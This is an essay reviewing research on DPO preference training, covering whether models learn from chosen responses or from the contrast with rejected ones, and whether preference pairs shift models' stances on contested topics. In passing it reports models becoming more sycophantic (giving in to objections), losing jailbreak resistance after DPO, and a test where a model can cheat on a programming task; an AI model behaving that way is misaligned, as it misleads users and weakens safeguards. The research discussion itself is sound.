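The proposed test with cut-off rejections keeps the chosen responses fixed and changes only what they are compared with. Two studies varied ordinary responses in a similar way and reached different conclusions. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a model learns mainly from the chosen response, so making the rejected one worse soon stops helping. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model learns from the difference between the two responses, so it can improve by training on pairs in which both are weaker than its own. Both groups ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through SFT but not preference training.

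### Where the DPO loss is lowest

Pan and colleagues work out which model would minimise the DPO loss if training could reach the minimum. For a given prompt, let p⁺(y) be the share of chosen responses that consist of the text y, and p⁻(y) the share of rejected ones. Assume also that the two responses in a pair are independent of each other. Pan and colleagues differentiate the loss, but a shorter route gives the same result:

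1. Two texts a and b can form a pair in two ways. The chosen response is a with probability p⁺(a) · p⁻(b), and it is b with probability p⁺(b) · p⁻(a).
2. The loss on these pairs is lowest when σ( h(a) − h(b) ), the model's predicted probability that a is the chosen one, equals the true share.
3. Writing that share as odds and taking logarithms gives h(a) − h(b) = log( p⁺(a)/p⁻(a) ) − log( p⁺(b)/p⁻(b) ).
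4. The implicit reward of a text y is therefore log( p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ) plus a constant. Since h is β log(π/π₀), the best model is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1".

In the special case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, p⁻ equals π₀, the two cancel, and π equals p⁺. DPO then reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, as perfect imitation would, so the model can't be better on average than those responses. Pan and colleagues extend this to DPO in general, calling it intuitively unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones.

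Outside the special case, their formula doesn't support that intuition. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the chosen responses are correct 50 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 30 per cent, and they differ in no other way. The formula multiplies the model's odds of a correct answer by (0.5/0.3) / (0.5/0.7), or 2.33. With β at 1, the model would end up at 78 per cent, well above both the chosen and the rejected responses. With β at 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used, the factor is 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800, and nearly every answer would be correct. Real training stops far short of the minimum the formula describes, but the formula depends on the ratio between chosen and rejected responses, which is much closer to Geng and colleagues' view than to Pan and colleagues' summary of the formula.

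A second derivation covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. The gradient ∇log π(y⁻|x) averages to zero over responses sampled from the model itself, so the rejected responses have almost no effect on average as long as the weight factor stays near 0.5. The update is then roughly an SFT step on the chosen responses, with a pull back towards the reference model. With the best UltraFeedback responses as chosen, this kind of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same responses. Scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

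### Changing one side at a time

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. The margins below are the differences between the average reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

| Chosen | Rejected | Reward margin | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
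|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. The wider margin can't fully explain the larger gain, because best-against-low and low-against-worst pairs have similar margins but lead to win rates of 34.5% and 25.8%.

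The rejected response also matters. With the best of five responses as chosen, rejecting the worst gave the highest score in every column. This doesn't contradict the poor results from rejecting the worst of 400 samples, because here the worst came from only five. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of human-written conversations, the same pairing had the highest win rate, by 1.3 points.

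Pan and colleagues also built datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Widening the margin from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0, and in another set, widening the margin from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2. By contrast, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 when the margin stayed at about 3.5. The same improvement raised scores by 3.0 points on MMLU, 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 on GSM8K. The quality of the chosen responses therefore has a large effect mainly on how a judge rates chat answers.

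### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues set two conditions for delta learning. The chosen response must be no better than what the model can already write, so that SFT on it doesn't help, and training on the pair must still make the model's responses better than the chosen one.

The first test of this used a countable quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training, and nearly all the training responses had fewer.

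| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading responses reduced the model's heading count towards three. DPO on the same responses, paired with two-heading ones, raised it to 81.1 per response, with almost every word becoming a heading. SFT can also overshoot, since training on nine-heading responses produced 24.6 headings. But the reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the difference in headings decides the result.

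This is strong evidence that a model can go beyond its chosen responses. It's also a warning, because the model learned a surface feature and no pair contained information about where to stop. No reader would want the model's answers, even though they improved nearly fourteenfold on the measure used.

The gains in general quality were much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5.

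In another test, they used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as the chosen responses and those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling as the rejected ones. The average rose to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Because the chosen responses were only as good as what the model already produced, imitating them could not have improved it.

### Replacing strong teachers with small ones

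The larger experiment starts from the recipe for Tülu 3, in which models of up to 72 billion parameters generate the responses and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts, about 265,000. A small Qwen or Llama model generated every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family generated every rejected one.

| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
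|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, untrained | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| + DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| + DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| + DPO, Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

"Untrained" here means that Geng and colleagues did no further training on the model. Training on pairs from two small models worked as well as training on pairs that required far stronger models. Replacing the rule "bigger is better" with GPT-4o's labels didn't help either. Those labels matched the rule on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

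However, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen is a weak teacher only on average. It scores twice as high as Tülu on MATH, and Tülu was still 20 points behind it after training, so Tülu's gain on that benchmark is unsurprising. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about 35 per cent of the total improvement. The pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen are a cleaner test, since their chosen responses come from a model 11.4 points below Tülu. Training on them still raised Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.0 to 79.8, well above the teacher's 66.2, but the average rose by only 2.1 points.

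Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only until it roughly matched that of the model being trained. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. Two pairings made Tülu worse, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making Tülu less likely to produce the rejected responses even though they were much better than anything it could write.

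### Why subtracting two poor teachers can work

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. The vector θ* is perpendicular to that plane. A model is a vector θ perpendicular to its own plane, and its accuracy is 1 − α/180°, where α is the angle between θ and θ*.

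Two teachers label every input. The student raises the log-probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's, so the two changes cancel wherever the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

where θ_c is the stronger teacher, θ_r the weaker one, and the division gives each arrow a length of 1. The stronger teacher's arrow lies closer to θ*, so this difference always points partly towards θ*, however bad both teachers are. It also points partly sideways, because of the teachers' errors. The sideways part is most harmful when it lines up with the student's own errors, and in a space of many dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions at least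 90 per cent of teacher pairs will help.

The proof guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are at right angles to one another, the student can reach at most 80.2 per cent, and training for too long would lower that figure towards 57. If the two teachers' errors point the same way, most of them cancel in the subtraction, and the student could reach 87 per cent. This may partly explain why two models from one family make useful pairs, since the faults they share cancel. A habit that only one of them has stays in the difference, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

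### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from which model writes the rejected responses. In Pan and colleagues' special case, and in their derivation about SFT, it is the model in training or its frozen copy. If the chosen responses are worse than the model's own, such pairs train it to prefer the worse response, so delta learning would also predict harm. Geng and colleagues avoid this by taking the rejected response from a model weaker than the one that wrote the chosen response.

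Another part comes from treating every response as separate. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. But responses in a real model share parameters, so training on some responses can change the probability of others. For example, answers with 81 headings appeared in none of the pairs, but DPO made the model write them routinely.

Pan and colleagues doubt that a model can become *much* better than its chosen responses. Geng and colleagues report gains even when those responses are clearly weak, but the gains on general benchmarks are mostly between 0.6 and 2.1 points, so both can be right. The two papers disagree about whether chosen responses should be better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues found steady gains from better ones, while Geng and colleagues found that the benefit soon fades. Pan and colleagues don't report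 how the starting model's own answers score on their scale, so their weaker chosen responses may lie in the range where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters.

Later work suggests that models don't reliably learn from the gap between two answers alone. Curci and colleagues found that a small OLMo model learned almost nothing from pairs generated by two fixed models. They also trained six larger or more fully trained models on pairs that preferred Qwen3-4B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's. Three got worse, and the others stayed level or gained much less than they did from judged data. In contrast, Geng and colleagues had earlier found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model improved from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on their pairs and to 54.8 when trained on judged pairs.

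Length may explain some of this. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs, the chosen response is longer about 82 per cent of the time, so length is an easy cue. But in Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses are shorter, averaging 709 tokens against 777 for the rejected ones.

Model size is also an uncertain guide to response quality. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. In most pairs both responses were wrong, so the known answers couldn't show which was better. Among pairs where they could, the labels were right in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of those from agent tasks, but in only about 66 per cent of those from reasoning tasks. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

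A mathematics experiment fits neither account well. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of solutions from a smaller model, with every combination of right and wrong answers for the chosen and rejected solutions. All four versions improved accuracy, from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0, even the one in which the chosen solutions were wrong and the rejected ones right. The solutions may have differed in some other useful way, or part of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical text of almost any kind.

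### What a broken rejected response would add

Pan and colleagues' formula gives a definite prediction for a dataset in which some rejections are garbled. Suppose a share g of them is text that never appears among the chosen responses, and let q(y) be the share of the remaining rejections that consist of y. Every ordinary response then has

p⁻(y) = (1 − g) · q(y)

The factor 1 − g is the same for every ordinary response, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The best model is therefore the same as it would be without the broken pairs, except that it never writes garbled text. The broken pairs do no harm, but they don't teach the model which ordinary response is better.

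The worry about high-contrast pairs is about the case where every rejection is garbled. In that case, the data contains no comparison between two ordinary responses, and the minimum of the loss favours no such response over another. Even then, each training step also makes a chosen response more likely, so a model would imitate the chosen responses somewhat before the weight factor shrank. Cai and colleagues' results with gibberish rejections fit this well.

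Delta learning leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. Geng and colleagues require the chosen response to be better along "informative axes", and a model that already writes clean sentences has little to learn from being trained away from gibberish. But they don't say how to recognise an informative axis before training, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Their data probably contained some broken rejected responses. The rejected responses from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen average 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the chosen ones, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves up to the length limit. Those pairs produced the smallest gain of the three datasets, but they also had the weakest chosen responses.

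An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by keeping the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's answers as chosen and replacing every rejected answer with garbled text. Tülu should keep most of its 6.2-point gain if it learns from the quality of the chosen answers. If it learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, most of the gain should vanish, since SFT helped Tülu only when the examples came from stronger models.

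### Delta learning in released models

The Allen Institute for AI used the method for its open Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version had already learned so much by imitation that further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made it worse. The developers then used the same answers as chosen responses and paired them with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B, on 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because a faulty rejected response might provide a useful contrast. Any broken text from the small model would therefore have stayed in the data.

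For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1. It lowered the MATH and IFEval scores by 2 points each. These results support the claim that a contrast can help where imitation hurts, but not the stronger claim about weak data, because Qwen3-32B is far larger than the model being trained. For the version without long reasoning, the developers combined such pairs with pairs ranked by a language model and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

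The same data doesn't automatically work for other models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. DPO on Olmo's reasoning pairs at first left this model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The developers traced the problem to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the subnetworks. It had changed the top choice of subnetwork for 54 per cent of tokens. With the mechanism off, the top choice changed for 5 per cent, and DPO improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning.

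A difference between two models can also include things nobody wanted to teach. Blank and colleagues traced one model's habit of giving in to objections back to Olmo's preference pairs, and they tested 15 pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. Pan and colleagues' formula uses the same kind of ratio. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate of giving in less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect depended on the contrast.

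Safety results follow the difference less closely. After training on pairs from the two larger Qwen models, Tülu's score for resisting well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Geng and colleagues point out that the chosen model was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. But in their Llama pairs the chosen model was harder to jailbreak (95.0 against 87.0), and Tülu's score still fell to 73.0. It also fell, to 68.7, after training on Tülu 3's own pairs, so the prompts these datasets share may be partly responsible.

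### The case for negative examples

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that models learn more reliably from what is wrong than from what is better, which is nearly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' view. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no new experiments. What makes a response better depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so a choice between two responses loses most of the reasons behind it. Often the choice preserves a surface cue instead, such as agreement with the user, and Cheng sees this as the source of flattery in models trained on preferences.

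In this view, each prohibition can be checked separately, such as whether a response invents a citation. Each new prohibition rules out some responses without readmitting any, so enough of them should leave only acceptable ones. The model doesn't need a description of the ideal answer, because its earlier training already makes it favour sensible text. Cheng cites a method that penalises wrong solutions in mathematics without rewarding right ones and matches the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning.

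This argument is easiest to make for mathematics, where a program that marks every wrong answer must be able to identify the right one, so penalties contain the same information as rewards would. Open-ended requests have no complete list of errors to penalize. In Yan and colleagues' small network, some of the probability removed from rejected responses went to responses that appeared in no pair, which are not guaranteed to be good. An empty reply, for example, breaks almost no prohibition, and forbidding it requires some statement of what a reply should contain.

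Many prohibitions also depend on context. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, describing the same prompts differently reversed some safety labels. Some of the supporting evidence also doesn't come from negative examples alone. KTO, one of the methods Cheng cites, learns from responses marked desirable as well as undesirable.

Blank and colleagues' results count more directly against the claim about flattery, because adding the rejected responses made the flattery worse. Those responses came from a model that rarely gave in, so learning to avoid them also meant learning to avoid some of its firmness. A rejected response has both good and bad features, and DPO trains the model away from all the ones that the chosen response lacks.

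A garbled response is much closer to what Cheng has in mind, because it is obviously bad whatever the context. But a model learns almost nothing from a prohibition it already obeys. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and would use positive preferences for those.

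## Whether preference pairs change a model's values

A garbled rejected response takes no position on a topic such as immigration, so a model can't learn to move away from that position. Fluent rejected responses may often take the same position as the chosen ones, and then a model learns no more about values from them than from garbled ones. Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Value Drifts* by tracking models' positions during SFT and then during training on preference pairs.

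### How the study measures stances

The test questions come from PRISM, a dataset of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote to start conversations about values. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the prompts into plain questions, sorted them by subject and kept 11 topics on which people disagree, including abortion, the death penalty, climate change and immigration. They drew 50 questions per topic, 550 in all. The model answers each question in its own words, and GPT-4o labels the answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93 per cent of 25,000 answers, so the choice of labelling model probably matters little.

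Two numbers summarise the results. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15, and the changes for the neutral and opposing stances must add up to −0.15. Drift time is how far into the training run the change happens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With 50 questions per topic, a probability near one half has a standard error of up to 0.07, so drifts of a few hundredths mean little. If a stance hardly moved, its drift time is mostly noise.

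### What ordinary training changed

SFT changed models' stances a great deal, mostly early in training. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, made models more supportive instead. These changes match the stances in the data, where GPT-4o classified 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. The developers of both datasets, however, wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

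Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model). They report little or no drift in the models' values.

That fits most of their figures, but in their table SimPO raises support for action on climate change by 0.27. This is too large to dismiss as noise, and it is about 70 per cent as large as the change SFT made on immigration. "Usually small" would be a fairer description than "minimal".

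Even a change of that size needn't mean that the model took a new position. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced answers. Suppose a model trained on such data gives 60 neutral answers out of 100 on climate change, of which 37 are refusals, along with 35 supportive answers and 5 opposing ones. If further training only stops the refusals, and the model then answers those questions in the same proportions as the rest, support rises to 35 out of 63, or 56 per cent. That is a drift of 0.21 with no change in what the model argues when it answers.

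### Pairs that differ only in stance

Training on ordinary pairs might leave a model's stances unchanged because the chosen and rejected responses take the same stance, or because these training methods can't shift stances. To find out which, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each prompt twice, once with an instruction to strongly support a given value and once to oppose it. When asked how to deal with violent criminals, the model called the death penalty "just and necessary" in one answer and argued for rehabilitation and secure imprisonment in the other.

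The two answers in each pair express very different values. They differ little or not at all in quality, because the same model wrote both and both are fluent and on topic. Bhatia and colleagues trained models with the supporting answers labelled as chosen and, separately, with the labels swapped. If the models' stances move in opposite directions under the two labellings, a difference in style between the answers can't be the only cause.

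For Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, DPO on the supporting pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. The DPO run took about 890 training steps, compared with 5,700 for the runs on ordinary data. The model barely changed over thousands of steps on UltraFeedback, so its large change after far fewer steps on pairs with a value gap is strong evidence that the ordinary pairs lacked the relevant contrast.

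Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans towards and shifts it only partway towards others. They report in the text that the opposing pairs on immigration changed *support* by 0.46, but their full table shows that *opposition* rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. With the correct figure, this contrast almost disappears for immigration, since DPO moved the model 0.53 towards support and 0.46 towards opposition.

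The next table averages their results over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that the chosen responses took.

| Starting model | Stance of chosen responses | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
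| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The claim about partial shifts holds for Qwen, which moved about half as far on the opposing pairs, but not for Llama, which moved slightly further on them. Llama's opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so at least nine in ten of its answers opposed abortion afterwards. DPO can evidently override the stance a model learned in SFT.

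Bhatia and colleagues argue that some shifts are only partial because DPO's training signal is strongest for responses that already have a high probability under the reference model. But DPO's weight factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, whatever those probabilities are. A simpler explanation is that DPO works on ratios of probabilities. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by 10, a stance that starts at 40 per cent ends at 87 per cent, while one that starts at 5 per cent ends at 34 per cent and so remains in the minority.

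### Why the three methods differ

PPO barely moved the models trained on WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. But in the models trained on Alpaca, PPO on the opposing pairs moved stances by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did. On immigration, it cut support by 0.35.

These figures may be wrong, because Bhatia and colleagues print separate tables of drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, and the two tables match in all 198 entries. At least one must be a copying error. If the numbers are right for either model, PPO doesn't always preserve what SFT taught. One possible reason is that PPO learns from the model's own sampled answers, so it can only reinforce a stance that appears in them. A model that mostly refuses or stays neutral may rarely produce an opposing answer.

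SimPO's small effect may have a different cause. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, times β, and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin γ. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model reaches this margin quickly and changes little afterward.

Their settings make this doubtful. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 0.1 per token and lowers that of a 200-token rejected response by the same amount. With DPO and a β of 0.1, this cuts the weight factor from 0.5 to 0.018. With SimPO, a β of 2 and a γ of 0.5, the same shift gives a margin of only 0.4 if the responses start with equal average log-probabilities, and the weight falls from 0.62 to 0.52. SimPO's training signal should therefore last much longer than DPO's. Changing γ also made hardly any difference in their tests, which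 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the margin stops the training.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters, is a more likely cause. It was 20 times higher for DPO (0.00001) than for SimPO and PPO (0.0000005). Developers often use such settings for these methods, so the comparison is realistic, but it can't show which loss function is better at changing values. Running all three methods at several learning rates would help separate the effect of the loss function from that of the learning rate.

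### The effect of β

In the usual account of DPO, a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model. *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the software library that Bhatia and colleagues used, describes β this way. But they write that a smaller β keeps the model closer and a larger one allows stronger drift, and they report that experiments on three topics confirm this.

The formula for the optimal model, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* also derives, is consistent with the documentation because its factor e^(r/β) gets closer to 1 as β grows. If one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, when β is 0.1, but only by about 1.5 when β is 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues describe the equivalent setting for PPO in the usual way, with a larger value keeping the model closer to its starting point.

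The reported results could still be accurate, because β also multiplies the size of each DPO step. In a short run, a larger β might move a model faster towards an optimum that is closer to the starting model, though optimisers that rescale their steps would weaken this effect. This result alone isn't a good reason for a developer who wants larger changes in values to raise β.

### How much chosen and rejected responses differ in values

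Bhatia and colleagues also had GPT-4o estimate the stances of the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the two stances were nearly the same in most pairs on the 11 topics. They cite three audits by other researchers in support, some more convincing than others.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted texts from HH-RLHF into seven kinds of value. Five annotators labelled 6,501 examples, and a small language model trained on those examples labelled the rest. The shares of each value are almost identical in chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge accounts for 33.84 per cent of chosen texts and 33.71 per cent of rejected texts, and justice and rights accounts for 1.76 per cent of each.

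However, the classifier read only the first 128 tokens of each conversation, and the chosen and rejected texts are identical up to the final reply. That limit is roughly 500 characters of English, while the average text in the dataset has about 950, so in many pairs the classifier must have seen mostly or only the shared part. The labels also often describe the user's request. For example, in one conversation labeled "justice and rights", a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies "Are you sure you want to do that?" This method would probably produce nearly equal shares even if the final replies differed sharply.

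Equal totals could also result from differences that cancel out. If half the pairs preferred an answer for the death penalty and the other half preferred one against it, every pair would have a wide value gap, but the totals would still match. DPO on such data would probably not move the model much either way. An experiment in *Where Do LLM Values Come From* suggests that this happens with HH-RLHF. A model trained with DPO on only the helpfulness pairs that favoured less safe values became less safe than it did after training on the full set.

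Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, because they examined the responses themselves and then trained models on them. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. On the first scale, for example, a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" might draw on religious faith or be purely secular.

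In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

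They then built three preference datasets from the prompts in PRISM. The responses in the first came from one Llama model sampled normally, those in the second came from 21 models, and those in the third came from one Llama model asked for diverse values. A judge based on GPT-4o picked whichever response better fitted a target value, such as tradition. Llama models trained on either of the first two datasets with SFT, DPO or a form of reinforcement learning fitted the target better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the third did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

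The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so any biases it has affect both steps, but that applies to all three datasets. The experiment supports Bhatia and colleagues' main conclusion in a different way. The training methods can teach values when the responses in a pair differ in values, but sampling from many models doesn't ensure that they do. Zhang and colleagues got more variety from one model with a one-sentence instruction than from 21 models.

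The third audit's findings partly contradict the claim that Bhatia and colleagues cite it to support. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features on which paired responses most often differ, without choosing the features in advance. They then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

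| Dataset | Feature of a response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points |

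Movva and colleagues found that pairs in PRISM, a dataset whose responses came from ordinary sampling, differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Pairs in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built by asking a model for responses that reflect diverse values, differ more in content.

Few ordinary pairs seem to set one political position against another. But in many, one response refuses, gives an opinion or admits doubt where the other does not, and people's choices clearly lean one way. These differences can also affect training. A reward model trained on LMArena's votes did poorly on safety questions. Reversing the labels of 1,000 pairs in which users had preferred harmful content to a refusal raised its accuracy to 46.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

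A feature's name can be misleading unless it is checked against the text. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts, so the lower win rate need not reflect hostility to environmental values. The method used only 32 features per dataset, so it would probably miss a value difference confined to a very small share of pairs.

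### Evidence from Gemini and Olmo

A test on much larger models gives a result similar to Bhatia and colleagues' finding about SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post on the Alignment Forum, Engels and colleagues applied only Gemini's usual SFT to the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They then compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through all the later training stages.

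The comparison covers conduct, not political stances. The tests include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, dilemmas in which a model can make the wrong choice, and a programming task on which it can cheat. Automated judges also checked responses to 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released models had very similar results across the tests.

Engels and colleagues hadn't expected this result, and they warn against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The post also compares SFT with all later training together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference pairs. If the later stages concentrated on mathematics and code, they would leave safety properties unchanged whatever method they used. SFT may also pass on values that originally came from preference training. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for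 Safety Properties Fail*, shows that the SFT data include model outputs, and calls some of Gemini's odd traits hereditary. If the models that wrote those outputs had learned from preference pairs, SFT on the outputs could pass the effects on to the next model.

Results for Olmo, the Allen Institute's open model, suggest the opposite. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026) that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Two of the three also worked on the Gemini post, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain the different results. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a longer account of research on the same model, describes the test. Each of its 43,960 queries forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as goal orientation or responsiveness to trauma. A judge scores how strongly each answer favours either value, and a Bradley-Terry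 model ranks the values from these scores. The ranking changed most during the last round of SFT and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

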